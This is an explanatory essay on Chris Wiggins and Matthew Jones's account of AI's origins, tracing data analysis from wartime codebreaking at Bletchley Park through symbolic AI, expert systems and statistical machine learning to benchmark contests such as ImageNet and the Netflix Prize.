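# Chris Wiggins and Matthew Jones on codebreaking, computing and the rise of machine learning

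## Who are Wiggins and Jones, and what is their account of AI's origins?

Chris Wiggins is an applied mathematician at Columbia University and Matthew L. Jones is a historian of science at Princeton University. They co-wrote *How Data Happened* (2023), which follows the collection and use of data from the first statisticians to present-day AI. Wiggins and Jones trace the technology inside today's chatbots and image recognisers to codebreakers, intelligence analysts and engineers who had more data than anyone could read and built machines to find patterns in it. Histories of artificial intelligence commonly begin instead in the summer of 1956, when a group of mathematicians and computer scientists met at Dartmouth College under that new name. In Wiggins and Jones's account, the researchers who first called their work AI mostly tried to do without data and contributed rather little to the systems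 that now carry the name.

### The authors and their course

Wiggins came to machine learning, the fitting of models to examples, through biology. In *What Lies Beyond Machine Learning and AI*, a 2024 episode of the podcast High Signal, he recalled starting out in single-molecule biophysics and moving in the late 1990s to whole genomes and measurements of gene activity. Nobody had one correct model to fit to such data, so the work was to explore the data for patterns and turn a biologist's question into one that a statistical method could answer. He spent much of the next decade predicting which genes would become more or less active.

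In the autumn of 2013 he took a sabbatical at The New York Times, after a colleague warned him that a technology company would be too much like his day job. There he showed that machine learning could also predict which subscribers were about to cancel, and he went on to build the newspaper's data science team as its chief data scientist. He has since left, though many descriptions of him still give that title. Columbia College's *Chris Wiggins CC'93 Lends His Expertise as AI Adviser* reports that he became head of machine learning and AI science at CNN, a new post, in April 2026. It also announces his appointment as adviser to the college's dean on AI strategy. Columbia Engineering's *Wiggins Takes on New Leadership and Research Roles in AI* (2026) lists a visiting professorship at the University of Edinburgh from 2026 to 2029. He remains an associate professor at Columbia.

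Jones began by studying the mathematics of several centuries ago. In *A History of Data from the Age of Reason*, an interview with Jones and Wiggins, he told Hendrix (2023) that his larger question is how mathematics became so central to the way people organise societies. A fellowship between 2012 and 2015 let him study data science, computer law and privacy law, and by early 2017 he was working on a book about data collection by government intelligence agencies. That interest probably helps to explain why such agencies feature so prominently in his book with Wiggins. He moved from Columbia to Princeton in 2023.

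The two met in the spring of 2013, when Jones lectured at Columbia on the history of machine learning. Wiggins had been reading about the same history and was puzzled that statistics and machine learning were separate fields whose practitioners published in different journals and seldom talked. The two taught a summer course for data journalists with two colleagues. Shea (2022) reported in *What Is the State of Data Science Today?* that Wiggins spoke in 2015 at a dinner Jones gave for undergraduates. About half the guests were engineers and half came from the liberal arts. In a 2024 podcast interview with Alation, a data-software company, Wiggins said that by the end of the evening the students were saying the conversation could be a class.

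It became "Data: Past, Present, and Future". The first seminar, in early 2017, had 19 students, more than half of them computer science majors, according to Columbia News' *Collaboratory@Columbia to Embed Data Literacy Throughout Curriculum* (2017). Students read historical sources and ran the methods on a computer. Wiggins and Jones had planned a fairly narrow history of data science, but the students kept asking about ethics and about who gained from each new technique, so the teachers broadened the course. They taught it together until 2023, and most chapters of the book correspond to particular lectures.

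The book has thirteen chapters in three parts. The first part runs from the eighteenth century to the early twentieth. It covers Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer who applied the mathematics of star observations to crime and suicide, and Francis Galton, who devised the statistical technique of regression while trying to show how a nation might breed more "great" people, among others. In these chapters, people gain power by using data to win arguments about what is true. The second part, which contains nearly all of the book's history of AI, starts with the Second World War and continues through early AI, mass data storage, machine learning and data science. In this part, engineers take up the work of handling data, and holding and processing data in bulk is itself a form of power. The third part covers data ethics, advertising and venture capital, and possible remedies.

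### What they mean by "data" and "politics"

Jones told the Columbia reporter in 2017, "Data is not a natural thing, there are systems that produce it." Data in this sense are records that a person or institution decided to make, usually for a purpose. In *How Everything Became Data*, a review of the book for The Nation, Tarnoff (2023) explained this with crime rates. A crime rate depends on what the law counts as a crime, where the police patrol and which incidents they write down, but a reader can't see those decisions in the final number.

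Wiggins extends the point to present-day AI. Developers train chatbots partly on feedback from people who compare two answers and mark the better one, usually by following a rulebook that someone else wrote. Their judgements shape the product, whatever its makers say about objectivity. Chatbots therefore reflect such choices even though the raw text they are also trained on may look free of them, since nobody has sorted it into columns.

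Wiggins uses "politics" to mean the dynamics of power, not voting. The politics of a dataset is therefore about who gains power over whom because the dataset exists. Wiggins and Jones ask this about each new technique in their history, and they also ask who paid for it.

### Rules and examples

Wiggins and Jones's account of AI depends on distinguishing two ways of making a computer do something that seems to need intelligence. In symbolic AI, people build the program from explicit symbols, facts and rules of inference. In machine learning, the programmer fits a model to examples, so the program's behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. A spam filter, for example, is small enough to build either way.

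In the symbolic version, a programmer writes rules based on what they think spam looks like. One rule might move a message to the spam folder if the sender is not in the address book and the subject line contains "prize". Another might cover messages with more than three links and a request for payment. An advantage is that the programmer can say exactly why the filter blocked any message. But the rules fail when spammers spell the word "pr1ze", or when a school writes to a parent about prize day, so somebody has to keep noticing failures and writing new rules or exceptions.

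For the learned version, the programmer collects, say, 2,000 messages that people have already labelled, half of them spam and half wanted. The program counts how many messages of each kind contain each word. Suppose "prize" appears in 60 of the spam messages and 3 of the wanted ones, so it is twenty times as common in spam. Suppose "meeting" appears in 10 spam messages and 100 wanted ones, so it is ten times as common in wanted mail. If a new message contains both words, the program treats them as separate pieces of evidence, and spam and wanted mail arrive equally often, then it multiplies 20 by one tenth and gets 2, so the message is twice as likely to be spam as not. The programmer doesn't have to write a rule about the word "prize". When spammers change their spelling, people label some new messages and the program counts again, which updates the filter. People still decide how to label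 the messages, whether to count words at all, and how sure the filter must be before it hides a message.

Wiggins illustrates the same contrast with real examples of his own. ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, used a few rules about text patterns and a little randomness, but people felt an emotional connection to it. Wiggins contrasts it with programs that learn from labelled photographs how to tell cats from dogs. He likes to call these "cat face science".

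A model that counts words is about the simplest a program can learn. A neural network is a much larger model made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's outputs fit the examples. The idea goes back to 1943, but Wiggins told Alation that it became effective only when researchers built networks with many layers. They then began to call their field "deep learning". The computer scientist Jeannette Wing, who wrote an earlier book with Wiggins, dates the breakthrough to 2012 and credits the arrival of enormous amounts of digital data and computing power.

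A large language model is a neural network trained on very large bodies of text to predict the next piece of text. Nobody needs to label the examples by hand, because the word that comes next in the text is the right answer. To write a reply, the program computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Despite its size, such a model is like the second spam filter rather than the first. Northeastern University's *What's the history of artificial intelligence?* describes a 2024 lecture in which Wiggins said that researchers did not reach this point by understanding human intelligence precisely enough to program it into a computer.

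### Words as moving targets

People have used the term "AI" for different things, which complicates any history of it. "It's a moving target," Wiggins said of AI at a Columbia event in 2023, according to Cox (2023) in *How Data Happened*, an article that shares the book's title. "It means different things to different communities at different times." He thinks the same is true of most related terms, including some that seem well defined.

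"Statistics" is his favourite case. The word entered English from German in 1770 and meant the science of statecraft, which covered how to run a country and how to judge its greatness. It had nothing to do with mathematics or even numbers. When some writers in the early nineteenth century began to print tables of population, troops and livestock, traditional scholars mocked them as mere table makers, because they thought no table could capture what made a state great. The table makers won so completely that most people now use "statistics" as another word for numbers. By the 1950s the word had also taken on roughly the meaning it has in university statistics departments today.

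The meaning of "machine learning" changed faster. In the early 1980s, Wiggins says, the field was an outgrowth of artificial intelligence and cognitive science, with a little pattern recognition mixed in. (Pattern recognition was the postwar engineering field of sorting signals, characters and images into classes from examples.) By 2011, people in machine learning were not especially concerned with artificial intelligence, and their work was about data.

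Wiggins thinks the use of these words shifts partly in response to power, which in a university often means who is funding what. The term "AI" provides some direct evidence for this, since John McCarthy, who coined it in 1955, later recalled doing so while trying to get money for a summer study.

This makes Wiggins and Jones's thesis harder to test than it first appears. If "AI" means whatever researchers of the time called AI, the usual story is right and its history begins in the 1950s with symbols and rules. If it means the methods inside today's products, its history begins with people who learned from data. Since the answer depends on the definition, the parts of the account worth checking are those about particular people, methods and money.

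### The account as four claims

1. War made data analysis industrial. Wiggins and Jones say this of Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Jones told Hendrix that the decisive thing was not Alan Turing alone but the combination of people like Turing with a large staff and with machines that could handle data in bulk. Wiggins goes further: codebreaking drove much of the early development of digital computers, and the people who did it went on after the war to create something very like data science. The scale of the work is easy to document. The line of descent is another matter, because it needs a trail of people, machines or papers that leads from the codebreakers to the later methods. If postwar researchers arrived at those methods on their own, Bletchley Park was a forerunner and not an origin.

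2. Early AI researchers set data aside. The book's chapter on them has the title "Intelligence without data". Wiggins names Herbert Simon, a political scientist who attended the Dartmouth meeting and wanted researchers to study how people solve problems and then program machines to do the same. "He helped keep the data-driven paradigm down," Wiggins said. In the Alation interview he made the claim very broad: for the first half of AI's life, people in the field thought that data and machine learning were a bad idea. One early program that learned from examples would not refute that, but a substantial body of such work by researchers who called it AI would.

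3. Data-driven methods later won and took over the name. Wiggins (2024), in *How Data Happened*, a set of lecture slides, gives the order of events: neural networks triumphed first as "deep learning" and were "rebranded as 'AI'" in about 2015. The victory and the rebranding need separate evidence. Test results on shared problems can show that one method beat another, whereas the change of name has to be traced through what companies, funders and journalists wrote.

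4. None of this was inevitable. Political action on data, Wiggins and Jones write, requires people to see "how contingent—how not set in stone—our current state of affairs is". Jones's example is ChatGPT. It depended, he told Hendrix, on lax rules about privacy and about using whatever is on the web, on a form of corporate finance that could bear the enormous cost, and on a great deal of underpaid labour around the world, and a society could have arranged any of these differently. This is the hardest of the claims to test, since nobody can run the century again. It also sits uneasily beside something Wiggins concedes about the early AI researchers, which is that they may not have been wrong at the time. They had no web and no large stores of digital text, and Turing himself wrote in 1950 that a thinking machine would need far more memory than anyone then had. If so, they had less of a choice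 about method than the word "contingent" suggests. The claim is much stronger for the laws, the money and the labour than for the finding that models improve with more data and more computing power.

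## What did wartime codebreaking contribute to computing and data analysis?

Wiggins and Jones begin their account of the war in Poland. In 1932 Polish intelligence hired three young mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, to attack Enigma, a cipher machine that the German armed forces had adopted a few years earlier. It looked like a typewriter, but pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard and three wheels and lit up a substitute letter. At least one wheel turned with each keystroke, so the same key would usually light a different letter the next time. A receiver with the same machine and starting settings could read the message. Anyone else had to find the settings, and by 1939 there were about 150 trillion ways to connect the plugboard alone.

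Polish mathematicians broke Enigma by exploiting a German mistake. Operators twice enciphered the three letters that told the receiver how to set the wheels, and the repetition gave the mathematicians a pattern to work on. According to Zabell's *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (2023), the Poles read about three quarters of Enigma messages for much of the 1930s. By 1938 they had also built a machine, the bomba, to speed up the search. That December the Germans began choosing their three wheels from a set of five, which multiplied the work by ten. In July 1939 the Poles gave their methods and replica machines to the British and French.

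Wiggins told Alation that Bletchley Park then scaled this up. Turing arrived there in September 1939 and designed a more powerful machine, the bombe, which the mathematician Gordon Welchman then improved. The codebreakers had to guess a phrase that the message probably contained, known as a crib, and the bombe searched for wheel positions consistent with it. Wiggins described the search as one for output that looks statistically like German, which isn't quite how a bombe worked. Bletchley used statistics mostly in other parts of its work.

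He is right that Bletchley reached an industrial scale. The bombes made 273 runs in 1940 and 15,303 in 1944, and each machine cost about £7,500 at a time when a junior cryptanalyst earned at most £400 a year. But Smith (2014), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe*, found that managers did little to plan this expansion. Senior staff tended to keep their old methods until those methods broke down, and they didn't set up a proper system for sharing the bombes between sections until 1942.

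### Scoring a pair of messages

The bombes alone were too slow for the German navy's Enigma, whose operators chose three wheels from eight. That gave 336 possible wheel orders, and at 20 minutes each, a single bombe would have taken 112 hours to try them all. Turing invented a pencil-and-paper method, Banburismus, that could often identify the right-hand wheel. Knowing that wheel left 42 orders, which one bombe could try in 14 hours.

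Banburismus depended on finding stretches of two messages that the Germans had enciphered with the machine in the same sequence of positions. To find the right alignment, the codebreakers laid one message under the other, slid it along, and counted the places where the letters matched. At a wrong alignment, letters matched by chance 1 time in 26. At the right one, both letters in each pair had been enciphered with the same substitution, so the intercepts matched wherever the German texts did. Because some letters are much more common than others in German, the letters in correctly aligned naval messages matched about 1 time in 17.

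The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, and the weight of evidence is its logarithm. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper for newcomers, Turing (2015) called the Bayes factor "the factor". He measured the weight of evidence in decibans, with each factor of ten adding ten decibans. The unit was named after Banbury, where printers made the sheets for his section's codebreaking method. I. J. Good, a pure mathematician who joined the section in May 1941, suggested using half-decibans and rounding to whole numbers. The clerks could then add mostly single digits, which halved the time the method took.

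| Evidence at one position | Probability if aligned | Probability if not | Bayes factor | Half-decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters match | 1/17 | 1/26 | 1.53 | +3.7 |
| Letters differ | 16/17 | 25/26 | 0.979 | −0.19 |

*Bayes at Bletchley Park*, a memoir by the codebreaker Simpson (2010), gives an example in which two messages overlap by 32 letters, with 7 matches and 25 mismatches. Each match multiplies the odds by 1.53 and each mismatch by 0.979, which gives a Bayes factor of about 11.5. Adding the scores instead gives 21 half-decibans. There were 50 possible alignments, so the odds on this one started at 1 to 49 and rose to 11.5 to 49, or about 1 to 4.3. The alignment is still probably wrong, even though seven matches is far more than the one or two that chance would produce.

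Enigma messages were at most about 200 letters long, so simply counting matching letters often failed to show whether two messages were correctly aligned. Turing improved the test by giving extra weight to runs of matches. If "convoy" falls in the same place in both texts, six letters in a row will match, which is very unlikely at a wrong alignment. To work out how much weight a run deserved, Turing (2015), in *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions*, proposed taking messages the codebreakers had already read, sorting every nine-letter sequence alphabetically on punched-card machines, and counting the repeats. The scores therefore came from examples, much as they do in a spam filter that counts words.

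### Colossus and a different cipher

Bletchley's codebreakers used Colossus against a teleprinter cipher they called Tunny, produced by a machine from the Lorenz company. The German High Command used the cipher for messages to its army group commanders. Tarnoff wrote in his review that Colossus helped the codebreakers guess Enigma settings, but Copeland, in *Colossus*, lists this among the most common misconceptions about the machine.

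Tunny turned each character into five on-or-off pulses and added a stream of other characters generated by twelve wheels. In August 1941 a German operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters twice on the same settings, with small changes to the text the second time. John Tiltman, an army codebreaker, recovered both texts by hand. The mathematician William Tutte used the result to work out how the machine was built, though nobody at Bletchley had ever seen one.

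Tutte then found a statistical way to discover the wheel settings for a particular message. Two of the wheels had 1,271 possible starting positions between them. For each position, the codebreakers could compare the pulses those wheels would have produced with the pulses of the intercepted message, after some processing of both. At a wrong position, the two streams matched about half the time. A flaw in the way some of the other wheels moved raised this to about 55% at the right position. The codebreakers therefore had to count matches over thousands of characters for each position and look for a slightly high total. Max Newman, the mathematician who led this work, estimated that doing this by hand might take several hundred years for a long message.

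Newman had engineers build a machine with electronic counters, which began running in June 1943. It compared two loops of paper tape that kept slipping out of step. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, proposed generating the data from one tape electronically. People at Bletchley doubted that a machine with well over a thousand valves could be reliable, so he started building it on his own initiative. They first used his machine, Colossus, on a message on 5 February 1944. It read 5,000 characters a second, and ten were in use by the end of the war. Flowers worked out the design while Turing, who is often given the credit, was in the United States.

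Colossus produced a set of counts. This makes it a better example than the bombe for Wiggins and Jones's purposes, because it was an electronic machine for finding a faint statistical pattern in a large stream of data.

### The people who ran the machines

By the end of the war the bombe section had 1,676 women operators, mainly from the Women's Royal Naval Service (the Wrens), and 256 male mechanics from the Royal Air Force. Newman's section had 273 Wrens, 26 cryptographers and 28 engineers. Wiggins says that managers divided the work by sex from the start, regardless of who was good at mathematics. The figures broadly support this, though there were exceptions such as Joan Clarke, a codebreaker in Turing's section. Codebreakers kept much of the freedom of academics, while the machine sections ran more like a factory.

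Some of the routine work was statistical reasoning that a mathematician had turned into arithmetic. Simpson led a team working on the main Japanese naval cipher, JN 25, which replaced words with five-digit groups and then added numbers from a printed table to disguise them. His staff of civilians and Wrens tested whether a guessed number from that table was right by subtracting it from several intercepted groups and checking whether the results included groups already known from the Japanese codebook. Each known group had a score in a book, based on the logarithm of its Bayes factor. They added up the scores and accepted the guess if the total passed a threshold. Most of the staff had no mathematical training, and they didn't need any to apply Bayes' theorem this way.

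### Engineering, heuristics or statistics?

Wiggins told Alation that Bletchley did not use the mathematical statistics that universities had been developing for two or three decades. "The tools that were used were engineering and heuristics," he said. This is wrong as a general description. Turing wrote that nearly all applications of probability to cryptography depend on Bayes' theorem, and he derived his scoring formulas from it step by step.

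But "two or three decades" seems to refer more narrowly to the work of R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, who dominated academic statistics at the time and whose attacks had driven Bayesian methods almost out of the field. Wiggins knows about the Bayesian work, since one of his lecture slides is headed "Bletchley, Bayes, and Bell Labs". I. J. Good's career also fits this reading, because he had no graduate training in statistics and learned his Bayesian approach from Turing.

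In its early days, Newman's section judged a Tunny setting much as in a significance test, by asking how rarely a wrong setting would score so well. A score four standard deviations above average turns up by chance about once in 30,000 tries. With 1,271 settings to try, the staff put the odds that a setting with such a score was right at 30,000 to 1,271, or about 23 to 1. The true odds were nearer 3 to 1, and the section wasted time on messages it had set wrongly.

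The earlier reasoning left out how probable the score was if the setting was right. Zabell takes a message of 1,080 characters with a 55% rate of agreement at the right setting. A score four standard deviations above chance is 606 agreements. That exact score is about 2,500 times as probable at the right setting as at any one wrong setting, but there are 1,270 wrong settings, so the odds that the setting is right are only about 2 to 1. The odds improve somewhat if no other setting has a high score, and they averaged 2.97 to 1 in Zabell's simulation. The staff got this right after the deciban arrived from Turing's section, and Good's transfer in 1943 seems to have been intended partly to bring over the Bayesian approach.

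Wiggins's word "heuristics" also partly fits. In one example, Turing needed a starting probability for a rule that would fix two letters in every message. He settled on 1 in 5 million, and called one of the numbers behind it "a complete guess". Simpson's team ignored starting odds and gave unknown code groups a neutral score, because that was faster and lost little accuracy. Simpson also thought an experienced codebreaker's hunch could sometimes matter more than the arithmetic. Bletchley's codebreakers had a mathematical theory of evidence and were willing to take shortcuts in using it, which is close to how many data scientists work now.

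### From Bletchley to the Cold War

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, took data collection much further. By 1955, Wiggins and Jones write, more than 2,000 listening positions were producing 37 tons of intercepted material and 30 million words of teletype a month. Nobody made equipment that could store and process so much, so the agency paid companies to develop it. The book also describes declassified papers in which NSA staff discuss Bayesian tests repeated a million times or more and show little patience with philosophical objections to the method. Their attitude looks very like Bletchley's, and there was direct contact between the two groups. After the war, Good used a surviving Colossus to do a job for which the NSA had been planning a new machine, and the agency dropped its plan.

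Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the other main setting. The statistician John Tukey, who worked there and at Princeton, argued in 1962 that data analysis was a science in its own right and not a branch of mathematics. His argument is an important source for what people now call data science. But Tukey had spent the war working on how to aim guns, which suggests that war work other than codebreaking could lead to the same outlook.

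Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs who worked on ciphers, wrote a statistical description of English in 1945. It treated text as a chain of random choices, with the probability of each symbol depending on the ones before it. He judged it "sufficiently close to English for many cryptographic purposes". Wiggins calls it a "small language model" and jokes that it was a parakeet compared with today's parrots. The comparison is fair as far as the task goes, since both kinds of model give probabilities for what comes next, but Shannon's could use very little preceding text and had no neural network to train.

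Wiggins and Jones also describe how military data processing spread to business. SAGE, the American air-defence network of the 1950s, sent radar data to computers so that operators could track aircraft in real time. IBM, which built those computers, drew on the experience when it developed SABRE, a reservation system for American Airlines. This is good evidence that companies adopted data-handling methods that the military had funded. It is not evidence about codebreaking in particular, because SAGE developed from work on radar.

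### What could get past the secrecy?

Britain kept its wartime successes against German ciphers secret until 1974. David Kahn's long history *The Codebreakers*, published in 1967, does not mention Bletchley. Before 1974, any influence from the codebreaking work had to spread without an explanation of where it came from, and some parts of the work spread more easily than others.

Codebreakers could use what they had learned as long as they didn't talk about it. Newman moved to the University of Manchester, received racks of parts from dismantled Colossi, and set up the laboratory where, in June 1948, an electronic computer first ran a program stored in its own memory. Turing designed another stored-program computer at the National Physical Laboratory, and it led to a successful line of British commercial machines. Copeland argues that both men knew large electronic computers were practical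 because they had seen Colossus. The idea of a stored program came earlier, though, from Turing's 1936 paper. The Americans developed computers separately through ENIAC, which the US Army ordered in 1943 to calculate the paths of artillery shells. ENIAC became public soon after the war, while Churchill had most of the Colossi broken up. So Wiggins's claim that codebreaking drove much of the early development of computers is strong for Britain but weaker for the United States.

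Secrecy did less to hinder the spread of money and machines than of anything else. A company that developed a storage device for the NSA could sell a bank a similar one without revealing how the NSA used the original. Such sales gave banks more computing capacity, but didn't teach them how to fit a model to examples.

Secrecy restricted the codebreakers' ideas most, but some were published. Good drafted a book on probability and evidence in 1946 and published it in 1950. It had a chapter on the weight of evidence and credited Turing, but it presented the deciban as borrowed from acoustics and left out Banburismus. In 1953 Good published a formula that Turing had devised for naval Enigma. Enigma operators picked three-letter groups from a book of 17,576 and favoured some over others, so the codebreakers needed to estimate how likely each group was, including groups they had rarely or never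 seen.

Suppose they had collected 1,000 groups, and that 300 different groups appeared once and 60 appeared twice. The obvious estimate for the probability of a group seen once is 1 in 1,000. Turing's formula multiplies 2/1,000 by 60/300 and gives 4 in 10,000. The probability taken from groups already seen goes to those that have not appeared yet, which together get 300/1,000, or 30%. Researchers in speech recognition later used the same method for word sequences missing from their data. This is probably the clearest connection between Bletchley and statistical models of language, and it was made through an ordinary journal article that did not mention Good's employer, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

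Other parts of the Bletchley method had more than one inventor. Abraham Wald in the United States and George Barnard in Britain each worked out, independently of Turing, how to test a hypothesis as evidence comes in and stop when there is enough. The American codebreaker William Friedman had published in 1922 on counting matches between texts. An engineer in the 1950s who classified a signal by adding up logarithms might have learned the technique from Good or Wald, or worked it out alone, so its resemblance to Banburismus is weak evidence that it came from Bletchley.

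Secrecy also kept Bayesian statisticians from using their best example. At a 1971 conference that Zabell attended, an audience member told Good that Bayesian methods had no real practical application. Good had used them daily against the German navy's messages, but he could not say so in public.

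## How did machine learning displace rule-based AI?

Wiggins traces two ideas about intelligent machines to walks that codebreakers took together at Bletchley Park. One was that a machine might learn from experience, and the other was that it might reason from facts using the rules of logic and mathematics. Alan Turing talked about such machines during the war with younger colleagues, including I. J. Good and Donald Michie, and later wrote about both ideas.

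Turing's 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, is mostly about learning. It describes an "unorganised machine", whose parts start out connected more or less at random, and compares it to the cortex of an infant. A teacher then shapes the machine with rewards and punishments. The report also treats much problem-solving as a search, in which a machine could look through possible proofs until it found one that gave the answer.

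In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave a practical reason to prefer learning. He guessed that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation, even if they discarded none of their work. He thought it would be quicker to write a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He also suggested that the child machine might have a complete system of logical inference built in, so he didn't treat rules and learning as rivals.

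In the early 1960s Michie built a device from 304 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. In 1968 he and R. A. Chambers published Boxes, a program that learned by trial and error to balance a pole on a moving cart. Muggleton, a computer scientist who later worked with Michie, lists Boxes as an early example of the learning machine Turing had proposed. Because Michie had been at Bletchley, this is the kind of link between codebreaking and machine learning that would support Wiggins and Jones's account. But few AI researchers of the 1960s followed Michie into machine learning.

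### Why most AI researchers chose rules

In their 1955 Dartmouth proposal, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence "so precisely" that a machine could simulate it. The proposal also listed "neuron nets", the subject of Minsky's own early work, so it was not only a plan for writing rules. In 1973, during a public debate over whether AI had delivered enough to deserve its funding, McCarthy said he had invented the name "artificial intelligence" to get money.

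Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell came to Dartmouth with a working program, which was more persuasive than a proposal. The program, called the Logic Theorist, proved theorems from a famous book on the foundations of mathematics, using rules of thumb to avoid searching every possible proof. According to Wiggins, Simon preferred studying human problem-solving to studying data. This preference also suited the computers of the time, because a theorem fits on one line while even a small photograph takes thousands of numbers.

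Simon put the case against machine learning most directly in a 1983 essay, *Why Should Machines Learn?* People learn slowly, and each person has to start from the beginning. Programmers can copy a finished program in moments, so Simon thought it usually made more sense to program the knowledge in. He made an exception for programs meant to explain how people learn. Easy copying later proved to favour machine learning too, since a company can train a model once, at great expense, and then run copies for millions of users.

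The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was a prominent supporter of neural networks. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, describes Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, a military-funded machine of the late 1950s that connected a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through 512 adjustable weights. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network with only one layer of weights could do.

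Suppose such a network has to output yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, and no otherwise. It adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. With both inputs off, the total is zero and the output must be no, so the threshold can't be negative. Either input alone must produce a yes, so each weight must be above the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights is also above the threshold, and the network wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

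An extra layer of units removes this limit, but researchers then need a way to train it. The method that caught on, backpropagation, starts with the error in the output, works backwards to calculate how much each connection contributed, and adjusts each one slightly. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. By then neural networks had vanished from the AI textbooks. So Wiggins's claim that early AI researchers thought data was a bad idea fits the 1970s much better than the 1950s, when Rosenblatt was about as well known as the people now remembered as AI's founders.

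### Expert systems and the bottleneck

Rule-based AI reached its commercial peak in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. A very small one for car repair might have three rules:

1. If the engine won't turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, replace it.
3. If the battery is flat and no more than five years old, test the alternator that charges it.

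Suppose a driver reports that the engine won't turn over, the headlights are dim and the battery is two years old. These facts satisfy rule 1, so the program adds "the battery is flat" to its list of facts. That new fact and the battery's age satisfy rule 3, so the program recommends testing the alternator. If the driver asks why, the program can print the two rules it used. The code that matches rules to facts contains nothing about cars, so it could also diagnose infections if someone supplied the medical rules.

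Supplying the rules was the hard part. A good mechanic also listens to the starter motor, but may struggle to describe how a bad one sounds. A corroded cable can dim the headlights too, so rule 1 needs an exception, which may affect every rule that depends on rule 1. Some systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but Haigh notes that they calculated it fairly arbitrarily.

Getting knowledge out of experts was difficult, and Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, called this the bottleneck of knowledge acquisition. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan wrote in 1986 that interviews typically yielded a few rules per person per day, while a complex system might need thousands. Quinlan's solution was a program that worked out a tree of questions from examples. Some AI researchers therefore returned to learning as a way to rescue expert systems.

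Rule-based AI lost its prestige and much of its research funding. Sales slumped, money for start-ups dried up, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999. But rules remained common in ordinary software. Haigh points out that companies went on automating their work with written rules, which they now called "business logic".

### Engineers who wanted the right answer

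Outside AI, engineers had been fitting models to examples all along. Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traces this work through pattern recognition and applied statistics. In the early 1960s, engineers at the electronics company Philco had a US Army contract to recognise features in photographs automatically. Others built systems to read the numbers on cheques or to find planes and tanks in reconnaissance pictures. By the late 1960s, most of these researchers cared little whether a neural network resembled a brain, as long as it classified things correctly.

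Wiggins and Jones emphasise that military and intelligence agencies paid for much of this work. The statistician Leo Breiman, one of the main figures in Jones's account, spent part of the 1970s trying to identify ships for what he called "spook agencies", and this kind of work led him to methods that could handle many variables at once. Military funding helps to explain how data-driven methods survived, but it does not explain why they displaced symbolic AI, because the US military also funded a great deal of symbolic AI.

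Language is the clearest case of learned models replacing written rules. Researchers in the 1970s liked to compare "Time flies like an arrow" with "Fruit flies like a banana". A program apparently had to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't before it could tell which word was the verb, so most AI language programs relied on hand-coded knowledge.

Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM used probabilities instead of hand-written rules. The sound alone can't show whether a speaker said "to", "two" or "too", but "to" is far more common after "want". Shannon had described English in much the same way, and IBM now had the computers and the text to make the idea useful. The largest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary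 of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. IBM didn't think of Jelinek's work as AI, but by about 1992, Haigh writes, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing sentences.

### Three contests

Machine learning researchers increasingly settled arguments by holding contests. In the common task framework, an organiser publishes a set of examples with the right answers, keeps the answers to another set secret, and ranks every entry by the same score. Wiggins and Jones attribute much of the field's rapid progress to this framework, because it allowed "efficient and unemotional judging".

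| Contest | Data | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST handwriting, 1992 | About 223,000 digits for training and 59,000 for testing, plus letters | Share of characters read correctly | About half the systems read over 95% of the digits |
| Netflix Prize, 2006–2009 | 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,000 customers | Typical error, in stars | Error fell from 0.9525 to 0.8567 |
| ImageNet, 2012 | 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories | Share of images with the right label missing from five guesses | Winner 15.3%, runner-up 26.2% |

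NIST, the US standards institute, ran a contest for the Census Bureau, which wanted machines to read handwritten forms. Census staff wrote the training characters, but high-school students wrote the test characters, and their writing was messier, so a system could do very well on the published examples and much worse in the test. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs later mixed digits from both groups into a new dataset, MNIST, which became a standard test for learning programs. The lab had been training neural networks on postal codes since the 1980s, and in 1996 its technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines.

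Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It measured accuracy by the square root of the average squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. The winning team reduced this error by 10.06% by blending hundreds of models. Blending works because different models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but nobody could explain from so many models why a customer should like a particular film.

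Wiggins and Jones write that such contests produce systems ready for immediate deployment. The Netflix Prize is a poor example, because Netflix adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest but decided that the final blend's extra accuracy wasn't worth the engineering work. The score also didn't measure privacy. Two researchers showed they could identify some of the supposedly anonymous customers by comparing their ratings with public film reviews, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest.

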